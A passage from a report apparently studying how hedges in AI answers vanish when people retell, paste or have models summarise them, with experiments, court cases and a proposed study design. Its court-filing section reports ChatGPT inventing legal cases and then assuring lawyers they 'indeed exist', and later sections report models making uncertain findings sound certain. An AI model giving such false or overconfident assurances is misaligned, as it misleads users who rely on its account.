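
A user can remember that the assistant was unsure and still tell the story as fact. The value k = 1/3 in the tram example is a guess that one retelling in three keeps the hedge. Research on word of mouth suggests that about a third of retellings do express some doubt, but usually too faintly to make hearers much more doubtful.

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), which reports a series of online experiments with more than 5,000 people. One of its opening examples is the "4% rule", a popular guide to how much retirees can spend each year. William Bengen, who published the finding behind it in 1994, warned that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from. He later said he was surprised by how quickly people dropped those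 caveats.

### Forecasts retold for money

In the main experiment, 540 Americans listened to two spoken forecasts of about a minute each, one of house prices in an unnamed city and one of an unnamed retailer's revenue. They then recorded a voice message passing on each forecast. One in ten had a chance to win $20, and the chance was higher the closer their message came to changing listeners' beliefs as much as the original did. The instructions advised them to pass on anything that would affect those beliefs, so leaving out a sign of doubt could lower their chance of winning.

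The researchers randomly varied whether each forecast predicted a rise or a fall and whether it sounded reliable or unreliable. For some participants, the reliable and unreliable versions differed only in words such as "definitely" and "possibly" and in a statement that the speaker was "highly confident" or "not at all confident". For others, the speaker's whole manner changed. The reliable speaker mentioned long experience in the industry and a body of reports, while the unreliable one hesitated, cited some men in a bar and admitted not understanding the economy.

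Another 1,510 people then heard either an original forecast or somebody's retelling of it, and knew which they were hearing. They said what they thought the forecaster had predicted and how likely the prediction was to be roughly right. Before and after listening, they also gave their own estimate of what would happen.

From these answers, Graeber and colleagues calculated how much of each kind of information the retelling removed:

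Share lost = 1 − (difference between versions after retelling ÷ difference between versions in the originals)

People who heard the originals placed the "rise" forecasts 1.37 standard deviations above the "fall" forecasts. Among people who heard retellings, the difference was 0.88, so retelling removed about 36% of the information on direction. The difference in perceived reliability shrank from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of about 90%.

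The table breaks this down in standard deviations. Perceived reliability is relative to the average, and the shift in belief is how far listeners moved their own estimates towards the forecast.

| Forecast | Perceived reliability, original | Perceived reliability, retold | Shift in belief, original | Shift in belief, retold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounded reliable | +0.63 | +0.03 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
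| Sounded unreliable | −0.55 | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Retelling made the unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and the reliable ones less so, until listeners could barely tell them apart. The unreliable forecasts did not become more persuasive than they had been, because retelling made both the prediction and the doubt less clear, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But the unreliable forecasts changed listeners' beliefs less than half as much as the reliable ones in the original recordings, and almost as much after retelling.

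Listeners knew they were hearing a retelling, yet on average they rated the retold forecasts about as reliable as the originals. If the woman's friends behave the same way, they won't suspect that she left out a hedge.

The experiment used economic forecasts recorded by two actors, not AI answers. Someone who repeats an AI answer can say "ChatGPT told me", and some listeners will doubt the claim for that reason alone. The participants had also agreed to pass the forecasts on, whereas AI users can choose not to repeat an answer. The experiment is therefore evidence about k but not about r, the share of users who repeat the claim at all.

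### What the retellings contained

Two people and a language model coded transcripts of the voice messages. Depending on the coder, 87% to 95% of the messages mentioned the direction of the forecast, but only 30% to 45% contained any sign of how reliable it was, even though a single "might" counted. Longer messages were no better. Among those of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, all three coders found a sign of reliability in only about 20%. The extra words were mostly about the arguments for the prediction.

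A retelling could also mention the doubt without conveying it fully. Even among messages that all three coders agreed contained some sign of reliability, retelling removed about 70% of the information, because speakers kept only one or two of the original's many signals. This affected listeners, since each additional word of uncertainty in a retelling lowered its perceived reliability by about 0.16 standard deviations.

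In these recordings, speakers' tone didn't convey doubt that their words left out. They hesitated and corrected themselves about as often when passing on unreliable forecasts as reliable ones. When their words gave no sign of a forecast's reliability, listeners learned nothing about how reliable it was.

Using percentages didn't help either. In a further experiment with 181 speakers, the forecasters gave figures for both the forecast, such as a fall of about 8%, and their confidence, such as "only 10%" or "more than 90%". About half of the retellings now mentioned reliability in some way, but only a quarter repeated the confidence figure, while 45% repeated the forecast figure. Retelling still removed 89% of the information on reliability. People who heard the forecasts directly took more notice of doubt when it came with figures than when it was only in words, so each omission removed more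 information.

These results give two estimates of k in the tram example. If any sign of doubt counts, k is between 0.30 and 0.45, and the hedged story leads to between 656 and 704 false beliefs, close to the 693 that the example assumed. But retelling preserved only about a tenth of the difference that listeners perceived. With k at 0.10, the total is 768, close to the 800 that would result if everybody dropped the hedge.

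### Why speakers leave the doubt out

Speakers might drop the doubt because they consider it unimportant, find it hard to express, or have forgotten it. Graeber and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations.

After recording their messages, some speakers estimated how much each kind of information would improve their chance of a bonus. Their estimates were 68% for reliability and 71% for direction. In another group, 64% admitted leaving out reliability. In a separate experiment, the researchers promised speakers a bonus if judges scored their messages well, and told half the speakers that the judges would score direction and reliability separately. Retelling still removed 65% of the information on reliability in that half, compared with 73% in the other.

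Neither difficulty nor forgetting explains why speakers left out reliability. When 97 people could choose which kind of information to earn their bonus on, 62% chose reliability, and on average they rated it slightly easier to convey. Almost all of them then passed on the kind they had chosen. When asked about the original forecasts after recording their messages, speakers distinguished reliable from unreliable ones as well as people who had just heard the originals.

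The remaining explanation is that people did not think of the doubt while they were talking. To test this, the researchers gave 244 speakers strong reminders. Before each recording, the speakers had to tick both direction and reliability as things they needed to pass on. While they spoke, the screen showed in large red text that their bonus depended equally on both. Nearly 80% of the messages now contained something about reliability.

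| What speakers had | Information on direction lost | Information on reliability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for matching the original's effect on beliefs | 36% | 90% |
| The same bonus, with forecasts that included percentages | 13% | 89% |
| Bonus for conveying both direction and reliability | 40% | 65% |
| Bonus for conveying both, with tick-boxes and an on-screen reminder | 53% | 39% |

The reminders removed the gap between the two kinds of information, but partly by making speakers worse at conveying direction. Graeber and colleagues suggest that talk about reliability replaced some of the prediction. This does no harm when the claim is false, because hearers get more of the doubt and less of the claim, but they lose useful information when the claim is true. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the tick-boxes, the red text and the extra questions that checked whether speakers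 understood the task.

The improvement was greatest for unreliable forecasts, where a hedge matters most. People who heard these forecasts retold now judged them about as unreliable as people who heard the originals did, and the remaining loss came from the reliable forecasts. Doubt may be easier to pass on than confidence once people think of it, or the reminders may have made all the retellings sound less certain. In the tram example, a k of 0.61, which matches the 39% loss overall, gives about 605 false beliefs.

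In everyday conversation, people rarely ask each other how sure they are or where their information came from. The researchers used a language model to find questions in 1,251 recordings of conversations in Britain. Of the 70,974 questions it found, 102 did so. Of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could only know secondhand, two did. When a friend asks the woman why the tram line bends, the question doesn't prompt her to mention that the assistant was unsure.

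People seem more likely to convey how certain a claim is when they hear certainty or doubt expressed elsewhere. In the British conversations, about 38% of answers contained some sign of certainty or uncertainty when the question did, compared with 27% when it didn't. People may simply use such words more on uncertain topics, but the experiment found a similar pattern. By the strictest coding, speakers conveyed the reliability of one forecast 24% of the time if the other forecast they heard contained words such as "possibly" or "definitely", and 13% of the time if it didn't.

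Expressions of doubt may also be hard to recall because they resemble one another. In the British recordings, phrases about reliability were about 40% more similar in meaning than statements of content. "I'm not sure" could belong to anything the woman heard that day, while a plague pit under a tram line is hard to confuse with anything else. Graeber and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they did not separately vary how distinctive the doubt was.

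### Rumours over several retellings

People retold the forecasts once, but they may retell a good story several times. In *From Rumors to Facts, and Facts to Rumors*, Dubois, Rucker and Tormala (2011) had already argued that people's certainty about a belief stands out less than the belief itself, so they tend to pass on only the belief.

Kellogg School of Management's *The corporate game of 'telephone'* (2011) describes two of Dubois and colleagues' four experiments. In one, people in a chain passed on a rumour that a restaurant used worm meat in its burgers. The first people learned that the source was highly uncertain, but the doubt faded along the chain. Later participants took the rumour as fact, and their willingness to eat at the restaurant fell sharply. In the other, people passed on a hotel recommendation. It stayed positive but lost its certainty, and people became less inclined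 to book a room. The researchers also found that people communicated certainty or doubt better when it was made more noticeable, either as they passed on information or as they received it. That fits the effect of the on-screen reminder in the later experiments.

Rumours also lose their sources. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, asked people to imagine that a childhood friend had warned them about a danger, such as a bear that had escaped from the zoo. Participants wrote what they would tell their best friend on the phone, then answered the best friend's question about how they knew.

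In one study, 694 people retold a rumour. Only some had heard it with a credible source, such as a friend's father who worked at the zoo. People dropped the credible source in 36.5% of retellings and invented one in 3.1%. They also shortened the chain of sources, so that a story from a friend of a friend became a story from a friend. Both credible sources and shorter chains made people more willing to share a rumour.

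With these two rates, it is possible to follow a source along a chain. If p is the share of people who hear the rumour with a credible source, the share in the next round is

p(next) = 0.635 × p + 0.031 × (1 − p)

If everyone starts with the source, 64% of retellings include it after one round, 41% after two and 28% after three. The share eventually settles at about 8%, when as many people drop the source as invent one. This assumes that later tellers behave like the participants and that each hears the rumour from one person.

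An assistant's hedge would probably disappear faster. The best friend in the experiment asked how the speaker knew, and most speakers who had a source gave it. In the forecast experiment, where nobody asked, fewer than half of the speakers mentioned reliability. If each retelling keeps the hedge 35% of the time and nobody adds one back, about 12% of listeners would hear it at the second retelling and 4% at the third.

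People who hear a rumour more than once have more chances to hear its source. Altay and colleagues simulated this with a transmission rate of 45%, the share of participants who received a story attributed to a credible friend of a friend and passed it on with the same attribution. The attribution died out when each person heard the rumour from one or two others, but persisted when each heard it from three. The condition is roughly

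k × s > 1

where s is the number of people from whom each person hears the claim. With k at one third, a hedge would need more than three tellers per hearer. The woman's friends hear about the plague pit only from her. Even when several people tell the same story, the model counts the hedge as kept if one of them mentions it, although hearing the claim repeatedly without a hedge might make it seem truer.

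Laboratory retelling chains may exaggerate how much people distort what they hear. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour and found no distortion, although chain studies had led them to expect some. But a rumour can keep its content and lose its doubt, so the details of the plague pit might survive retelling even if the hedge did not.

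### Details that speakers skip

A hedge might also lead people to leave out the claim itself. Liu and Fox Tree (2012), in *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, studied how people recalled precise quantities from spontaneous speech, some with a hedge, some with the filler "like", and some with neither. When listeners retold the conversation to another person, they were less likely to report the hedged quantities than the others. But they remembered the hedged quantities better when asked about what they had heard.

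In both sets of experiments, hedged material was easy to retrieve when someone asked about it. The results differ when nobody asks. Liu and Fox Tree's speakers left out the hedged details, while speakers in the forecast experiment mentioned the direction of unreliable forecasts about as often as that of reliable ones, but left out the doubt.

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone retelling a conversation can skip a number and still give a good account of what people said. The speakers in the forecast experiment earned money by passing on a message that consisted almost entirely of the forecast, so they couldn't leave it out. But the kinds of claim also differed, and no one has tested the same hedged claims under both sets of instructions.

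In one conversation, a user could easily drop one hedged claim and repeat another without its hedge. Suppose the assistant says that engineers moved the track in about 1904 to avoid a plague pit, but that it isn't certain. The user may leave out the date and keep the pit, because the story depends on the pit. If so, hedges reduce repetition mainly for incidental details, while the claim that makes the story worth telling spreads without its hedge.

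Users also have reasons for talking that the experimenters did not give their participants. Harris and McDermott (2025), in *The effect of social retelling on event recall*, point out that people often talk about an event less factually in company than when they are trying to recall it accurately. To compare these two kinds of retelling, Dudukovic, Marsh and Tversky (2004), in *Telling a Story or Telling it Straight*, asked some people to be entertaining when they retold a story and others to be accurate. The forecast experiments paid participants for accuracy, so they may understate how often people drop a hedge in casual conversation. However, speakers who worry about looking foolish may keep the hedge.

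Some people remove hedges on purpose, even with the original in front of them. *Against conventional wisdom* (Jensen, Krakow and colleagues, 2013) argues that researchers, press officers and journalists all cut caveats to make science simpler and more definite. In a study it cites, 43% of front-page newspaper stories about science rested on preliminary evidence, and only 18% of those described the evidence as preliminary or mentioned its limits. A reminder would do little to stop a writer who has chosen to drop the caveat.

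### Wordings that might last longer

These findings suggest several ways to phrase a hedge that might lead more people to repeat it, but nobody has tested them on AI answers.

One way to help a hedge survive retelling may be to give a reason for doubt that is specific to the claim, such as "The town's burial records show no graves at that spot." Such a reason doesn't resemble other expressions of doubt, so it may be easier to remember than "maybe". It is also content, and speakers in the main forecast experiment passed on about two thirds of the information about content that the researchers measured. The reason can be simple. For a medical finding, Jensen and colleagues offer a caveat that a young child could read: "This study used mice. Mice and people are not the same."

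The closest evidence, from the forecast experiment, suggests that hedges mostly do not survive retelling. When the versions differed only in words such as "possibly" and statements of confidence, retelling removed 92% of the information on reliability. When the unreliable speaker also gave concrete grounds for doubt, such as having heard the theory in a bar, it removed 89%. Adding these grounds had a much larger effect on people who heard the originals, so slightly more of the effect was left after retelling (0.17 standard deviations, against 0.06), but both remaining effects were small.

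That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the concrete grounds were about the speaker, not the forecast, and were mixed with hesitation and rambling. One participant, whose retelling the paper reproduces, mentioned the men in the bar and the speaker's poor grasp of the subject but never said which way revenue would go. If a claim is false, leaving it out like this is about the best outcome for a retelling.

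An assistant could also express the doubt with a noun, as in "There is a local legend that the tram avoids a plague pit." To retell this as fact, the woman would have to change the main clause, whereas with "I'm not certain, but" she only has to drop those words. She might still retell the legend as fact, since "the tram avoids a plague pit" is a complete sentence on its own.

An explicit request such as "If you pass this on, say it is unconfirmed" might work as the on-screen reminder did. But speakers saw the red text while they were recording, whereas a user reads the assistant's request before retelling the claim, perhaps days before. The speakers who knew in advance that judges would score them on reliability, but had no reminder on the recording page, may be a better guide. They still lost 65% of the reliability information, even with money at stake. The request would probably work best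 for users who repeat the claim straight away.

The request could also change r. It might make users consider whether an unconfirmed claim is worth repeating, or it might suggest that people pass the claim on. A reason for doubt is less likely to suggest this because it doesn't mention sharing.

Hearers can supply the reminder themselves. Derek Rucker, one of the researchers behind the worm-meat experiment, told the Kellogg School of Management that asking where a rumour came from and whether the source was certain is one of the most effective ways to stop it. The speakers in the forecast experiment could answer such questions accurately, so if her friends asked, the woman could probably tell them that the assistant had been unsure, though the British conversations suggest that hardly anyone would ask.

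## Copied text and rewriting by other AI systems

People who retell a claim aloud tend to leave out the hedge because they don't think of it while talking. A hedge in copied text stays with the claim unless someone copies only the claim, deletes the hedge or has an AI system rewrite the passage.

### Pasting, linking and screenshots

Suppose the woman in the tram example tells her friends in a group chat instead of over dinner. If she pastes the whole answer, her message includes every hedge in it but not the general warning. A friend who reads only the first lines will still miss a qualifier at the end.

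The position of the hedge matters more if she pastes only one sentence. In "The engineers may have moved the track to avoid a plague pit", the word "may" is copied with the claim unless she edits it out. "I could find no record of a burial ground at that spot" is a separate sentence, so her friends see it only if she copies it too.

If she sends a link to the conversation, her friends can read all of it, but they may read only what she types above the link. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked a source link in about a third of cases, even though they had a question to answer. A screenshot shows only what is in the frame, which may include the general warning.

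The table applies this reasoning to five kinds of warning. The entries are not measured rates.

| Warning | Whole answer pasted | Claim's sentence pasted | Link shared | Screenshot of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "may have" inside the claim | Stays | Stays | Stays, if opened | Stays |
| "I'm not certain, but" before the claim | Stays | Stays, unless the selection starts after "but" | Stays, if opened | Stays |
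| Separate sentence beside the claim | Stays | Goes | Stays, if opened | Usually stays |
| Qualifier at the end of a long answer | Stays, but easy to miss | Goes | Stays, if the friend reads that far | Usually goes |
| General warning on the screen | Goes | Goes | Depends on the linked page | Stays only if in the frame |

The hedges most likely to survive copying may also be the weakest. In the research that Kerr and colleagues reviewed, single words such as "may" changed trust less than a separate statement of uncertainty did. Suppose that "may" survives in every copy and lowers belief among readers from 50% to 45%, while a separate statement lowers it to 30%. The separate statement prevents more false beliefs only if more than a quarter of the copies include it. An assistant could avoid this trade-off by putting the reason for doubt in the same sentence as the claim, as in "The engineers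 may have moved the track to avoid a plague pit, although the town's burial records show no graves there."

### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings are public, so they show what some people copied from AI answers. In June 2023, in the personal injury case *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief in which lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

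In that case, when the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, ChatGPT answered that they "indeed exist" and were available in legal databases, according to the Wikipedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. One of the lawyers had searched for some of the cases without finding them. Proskauer, a law firm, quotes his explanation that he thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". His failed search gave him much the same information as the hedge "I found no source for this", but he relied on the cases anyway.

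Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, up from 1,434 in May, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. Most decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so the count misses cases where nobody noticed it.

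For most of these cases, the database doesn't show whether the answer carried a hedge. Vaquill, a legal data company, examined the 587 entries for American lawyers in the October 2026 file. The database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of them, and it has no field for the wording of the answer. About 57 entries name ChatGPT or a GPT model. ChatGPT displayed its notice about mistakes in January 2026, so some of these lawyers probably had a general warning on the screen. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the filings continue despite other warnings to lawyers in court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

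Some users may not have intended to consult an assistant. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search.

Citations also have little room for a hedge. If an assistant answers, "There may be a case called Smith v. Jones, but I couldn't confirm it," a lawyer who copies only the name into a list of authorities loses the hedge without deleting anything. Even the lawyers defending the Mata brief listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of their response, Castel notes, although they soon caught the mistake.

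Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of the references from 2025. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of such errors. The audit can't show how many authors had seen a hedge.

A correction can also leave the false claim in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which opposing lawyers pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The lawyer who filed it removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cited cases.

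### Summaries and paraphrases by a second model

A user may also ask a second AI system to shorten an answer before sending it on. That system can remove the hedge without the user noticing.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about some of the participants restated as a claim about patients in general. They also counted shifts from past to present tense and from findings to recommendations.

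Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, such as "the drug helps patients" rather than "the drug helped patients in this trial". When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of the summaries contained one, and the number rose to 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of articles as in summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal's review service. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. These results concern the scope of a conclusion, which is related to certainty but not the same, and neither version of the drug example contains a hedge.

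Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase 397 scientific findings or rewrite them as news, and paraphrase or simplify 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgements matched the consensus of human raters better than the average individual rater's did, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

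Four of the five models in the main test made between half and three quarters of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain. For uncertain radiology sentences, the share was 25% to 30%. The table shows results for three larger models on all the sentences, not only the hedged ones.

| Model | News version more certain | News version less certain | Radiology paraphrase more certain | Radiology paraphrase less certain |
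|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it when writing news, so not all models are biased towards confidence. Newer models may behave differently again. The news format explains only part of the change, because journalists' published versions changed the certainty of 23.9% of the findings, compared with 44% to 75% for the five models in the main test. That comparison is rough, since the journalists may have had other information.

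Repeated rewriting can remove more of the uncertainty. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the radiology sentences sounded more certain than the originals, and after five, 40% did. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

Explicit instructions only partly prevent models from changing how certain a text sounds. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, the share of news versions with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often. Such instructions would therefore help preserve hedges on false claims, but many hedges would still become weaker.

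Medical summaries give a rough estimate of k, the share of repetitions that keep the hedge. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three models 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The models wrote summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. In most cases, they left out about half or more of the findings. When they kept a finding, they preserved its level of certainty 34% to 46% of the time and turned it into a definite statement 38% to 45% of the time. Telling them to preserve uncertainty raised the share of kept findings with the same level of certainty to between 43% and 63%.

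With k between 0.34 and 0.46, the hedged plague-pit story would lead to about 653 to 691 false beliefs among hearers, similar to the estimate for spoken retelling when any sign of doubt counts. The match is only approximate, partly because about a third of the phrases that Du and colleagues tracked were firm denials such as "no evidence of". The estimate also doesn't account for claims that the second model would leave out.

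When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the uncertainty in individual phrases, it was right 78% of the time. Failure to recognise doubt therefore doesn't fully explain why the models left it out, just as it didn't for the speakers in the forecast experiment.

In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summarising transcripts of Japanese medical videos removed conversational hedges more than formal ones. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec favoured conversational phrases such as "I think", which may therefore be more likely than formal wording to be lost when another model summarises the answer.

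### Articles that become sources for other articles

AI systems also read what other AI systems have written. In October 2026, Liu's *When Generated Information Returns* simulated this with twelve facts and a false version of each. For example, the false version of a NASA briefing in Washington placed it in Houston. Four models wrote short articles from a mix of true and false accounts over five rounds.

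The first two rounds were the same for everyone. From the third round on, one group of writers read the previous round's articles, while the other read outside material instead. In every round, both groups also received six items with the false version and two with the correct one.

Liu counted an article as containing the false claim only if it included all the essential details. Liu separately recorded whether the claim appeared without a rejection, whether the article endorsed it, and whether the article rejected it. The table illustrates the four measures with the tram story.

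| Article text | Present | Present without rejection | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The line bends because the engineers followed the street." | No | No | No | No |
| "The line bends to avoid a plague pit." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Some residents say the line bends to avoid a plague pit, and others disagree." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The story that the line bends to avoid a plague pit is false." | Yes | No | No | Yes |

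The next table gives the results for the fifth round, with 96 articles in each condition.

| Measure | With outside material | With earlier AI articles | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim present | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| Present without rejection | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| Endorsed | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
| Rejected | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |

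Articles based on earlier AI writing contained the complete false claim more often, but seemed to endorse it less often. Only the increase is clearly different from zero, and one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles.

A cautious article can therefore still contain everything a later writer needs to repeat the claim. For example, a paraphrase of "Some residents say the line bends to avoid a plague pit" could drop "some residents say" and present the story as fact.

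Liu also tested whether removing the false detail from earlier articles would reduce repetition of the false claim. In the NASA example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". Two models then wrote new articles from either the original or the edited versions. Across the twelve facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 new articles based on the originals and 36 of 48 based on the edited versions. A second run produced 36 in both cases.

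The edits probably did little because the writers were still receiving the false claim from outside. One new article again reported that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston. These outside sources also explain why 85 of 96 articles already contained the claim without any recycled AI writing. The experiment can't show how long a false claim would last if an AI answer were its only source. If the plague pit appeared on only one website, correcting that page might do far more than the edits did here.

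## How to test which phrasing limits repetition

None of the experiments described so far tracks a hedged claim from an AI answer to the people who hear it secondhand. Graeber and colleagues came closest, but they required their speakers to pass the forecasts on. A full test would need to let people choose whether to repeat the claim, and it would have three stages.

### The three stages

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a simple method. In the first stage, participants put eight questions to a simulated assistant. Each question was already on the screen, and participants clicked "Send" to submit it, then watched a prepared answer appear as if someone were typing it. Prepared answers let researchers change only the hedge, whereas a live model would word its answers differently each time.

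Each question would have a true answer and a false one. For the tram line, the true answer is that the engineers followed the street, and the false one is the plague pit. Each participant would get four true answers and four false ones, chosen at random. The questions should be hard enough that few people know the answers, and interesting enough that people want to talk about them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 two-choice questions designed to produce low accuracy, low confidence and plenty of discussion. People first answered each question and rated their confidence.

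In the second stage, participants write or record a message to another participant about anything they learned from the assistant. They can leave out any claim, or send nothing. Half do this ten minutes later, after an unrelated task, and half do it two days later, because they may forget a hedge before they forget the claim. Writers can reopen the conversation and paste from it, and the software records whether they do.

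A flat fee for speakers is closer to the situation of the woman telling friends about the tram than a payment that depends on the listener's bets. For *Transmission*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) registered an experiment in December 2025 in which a listener divides $100 among three bets on a company's earnings. If the researchers select that decision for payment, the speaker receives the same payoff as the listener. This gives speakers a good reason to mention doubt, which the woman doesn't have.

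In the third stage, new people read or hear the messages and rate how likely each claim is to be true. Another group rates the same claims without receiving any message, because some people would guess that a plague pit explains the bend anyway.

### The nine wordings

Each participant would see one of nine treatments. The table applies them to the false answer about the tram.

| Treatment | What the assistant writes | Reason to test it |
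|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | "The engineers moved the track to avoid a plague pit." | The baseline |
| General warning | The plain claim, with "This assistant can make mistakes" above the chat | Covers every claim, hedged or not |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not certain, but the engineers moved the track to avoid a plague pit." | Lowered agreement with AI answers |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's unclear, but the engineers moved the track to avoid a plague pit." | Seemed to cast doubt on one answer rather than the whole system |
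| Percentage | "There is about a 30% chance that the engineers moved the track to avoid a plague pit." | Users like numbers, but few speakers repeated them |
| Specific reason for doubt | The plain claim, then "I found this in only one old guidebook." | May be easier to remember than "I'm not certain" |
| Hedge inside the claim | "The engineers may have moved the track to avoid a plague pit." | Stays when someone copies the sentence |
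| Request to pass on the doubt | The first-person hedge, then "If you pass this on, please say it is unconfirmed." | Reminders helped speakers convey doubt |
| Omission | The history of the line, with nothing about the bend | Leaves no claim to repeat |

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) provides a template for testing the general warning. The study recruited 2,800 people for four versions of a chat that differed only in the banner above it. One had no banner, and the banners on the other three ranged from "This chatbot is AI, not human" to a warning about flattery and its social harms.

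The percentage is worded as the chance that the claim is right, because some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took "85% confident" to mean something else. The reason for doubt has to be one that could also apply to a true claim. For example, burial records that show no graves would count only against a false claim, which would give that treatment an unfair advantage.

If the researchers hedged every false answer and no true ones, the hedges would separate true from false perfectly, which no current model can do. In the six treatments that hedge individual claims, and in the omission treatment, the assistant should therefore apply the wording to two of the four false answers and two of the four true ones, chosen at random.

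Random placement also allows a test for the implied truth effect. The unhedged false claims have the same wording in the hedged and plain treatments. If participants repeat them more often in the hedged treatment, the hedges on other claims have made them more believable.

### Outcomes and the formula

The first outcome is the repetition rate, r, which is the share of claims that appear in participants' messages. Coders need a rule for partial repetition. For example, the message "There's something buried under the tram line" leaves out the plague but keeps the false reason, so it should probably count as repetition.

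The second outcome, caveat survival (k), is harder to code. When one of Graeber and colleagues' human coders judged that a message conveyed how reliable a forecast was, the other agreed only 60% of the time, compared with 91% for the direction of the forecast. Coders could sort messages into four categories: the hedge survives in full, survives in a weaker form such as "apparently", disappears, or is replaced by a mention of the source, such as "ChatGPT told me". The researchers should decide before the experiment which categories count towards k. They can check the coding by asking the people who receive the messages how sure the assistant seemed.

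The third outcome is belief among those people, written as b1 for messages with the hedge and b0 for messages without it. Comparing the two groups of messages isn't enough, because people who keep a hedge may also write more cautiously in general. It is fairer to take messages that kept the hedge, delete it from a copy of each, and randomly show each reader one version.

The experiment would also test the formula's assumption that a claim whose hedge was dropped is as convincing as one that never had a hedge. If the assumption is wrong, readers would believe the claim less in messages that dropped the hedge than in messages from the plain treatment.

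This experiment can't measure m, the number of people each user tells, because the researchers choose who reads each message. The table therefore assumes ten hearers per repetition and 1,000 users who receive the false claim, as in the tram example. The results are invented.

| Treatment | r | k | b1 | False beliefs among hearers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | 0.20 | – | – | 1,000 |
| First-person hedge | 0.16 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 693 |
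| Specific reason for doubt | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 595 |
| Hedge inside the claim | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 874 |
| Request to pass on the doubt | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 748 |

In this example, the request leads more people to repeat the claim than the plain wording does, but it produces fewer false beliefs because people pass on the doubt along with the claim. The request would rank last in an experiment that measured only r.

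Measuring the same three outcomes for true claims shows how many true beliefs each wording loses. In the earlier comparison with omission, where 40% of the doubtful claims were false, hedging lost 1.5 true beliefs for each false one it prevented. If the specific reason prevents 405 false beliefs per 1,000 users shown a false claim but loses only 200 true beliefs per 1,000 users shown a true one, perhaps because users can check the reason, the loss falls to about 0.74 true beliefs for each false one prevented, with the same 40% of claims false.

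Interventions that reduce the repetition of false claims often affect true ones too. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, tips on judging cancer news lowered people's willingness to share false headlines by 0.31 points and accurate ones by 0.17.

### The number of participants

The size of the experiment depends mainly on r. To detect a difference between two repetition rates, p0 and p1, each group needs about

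n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0 × (1 − p0) + p1 × (1 − p1)] ÷ (p0 − p1)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (two-sided), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 20% to 16%, n is about 1,440.

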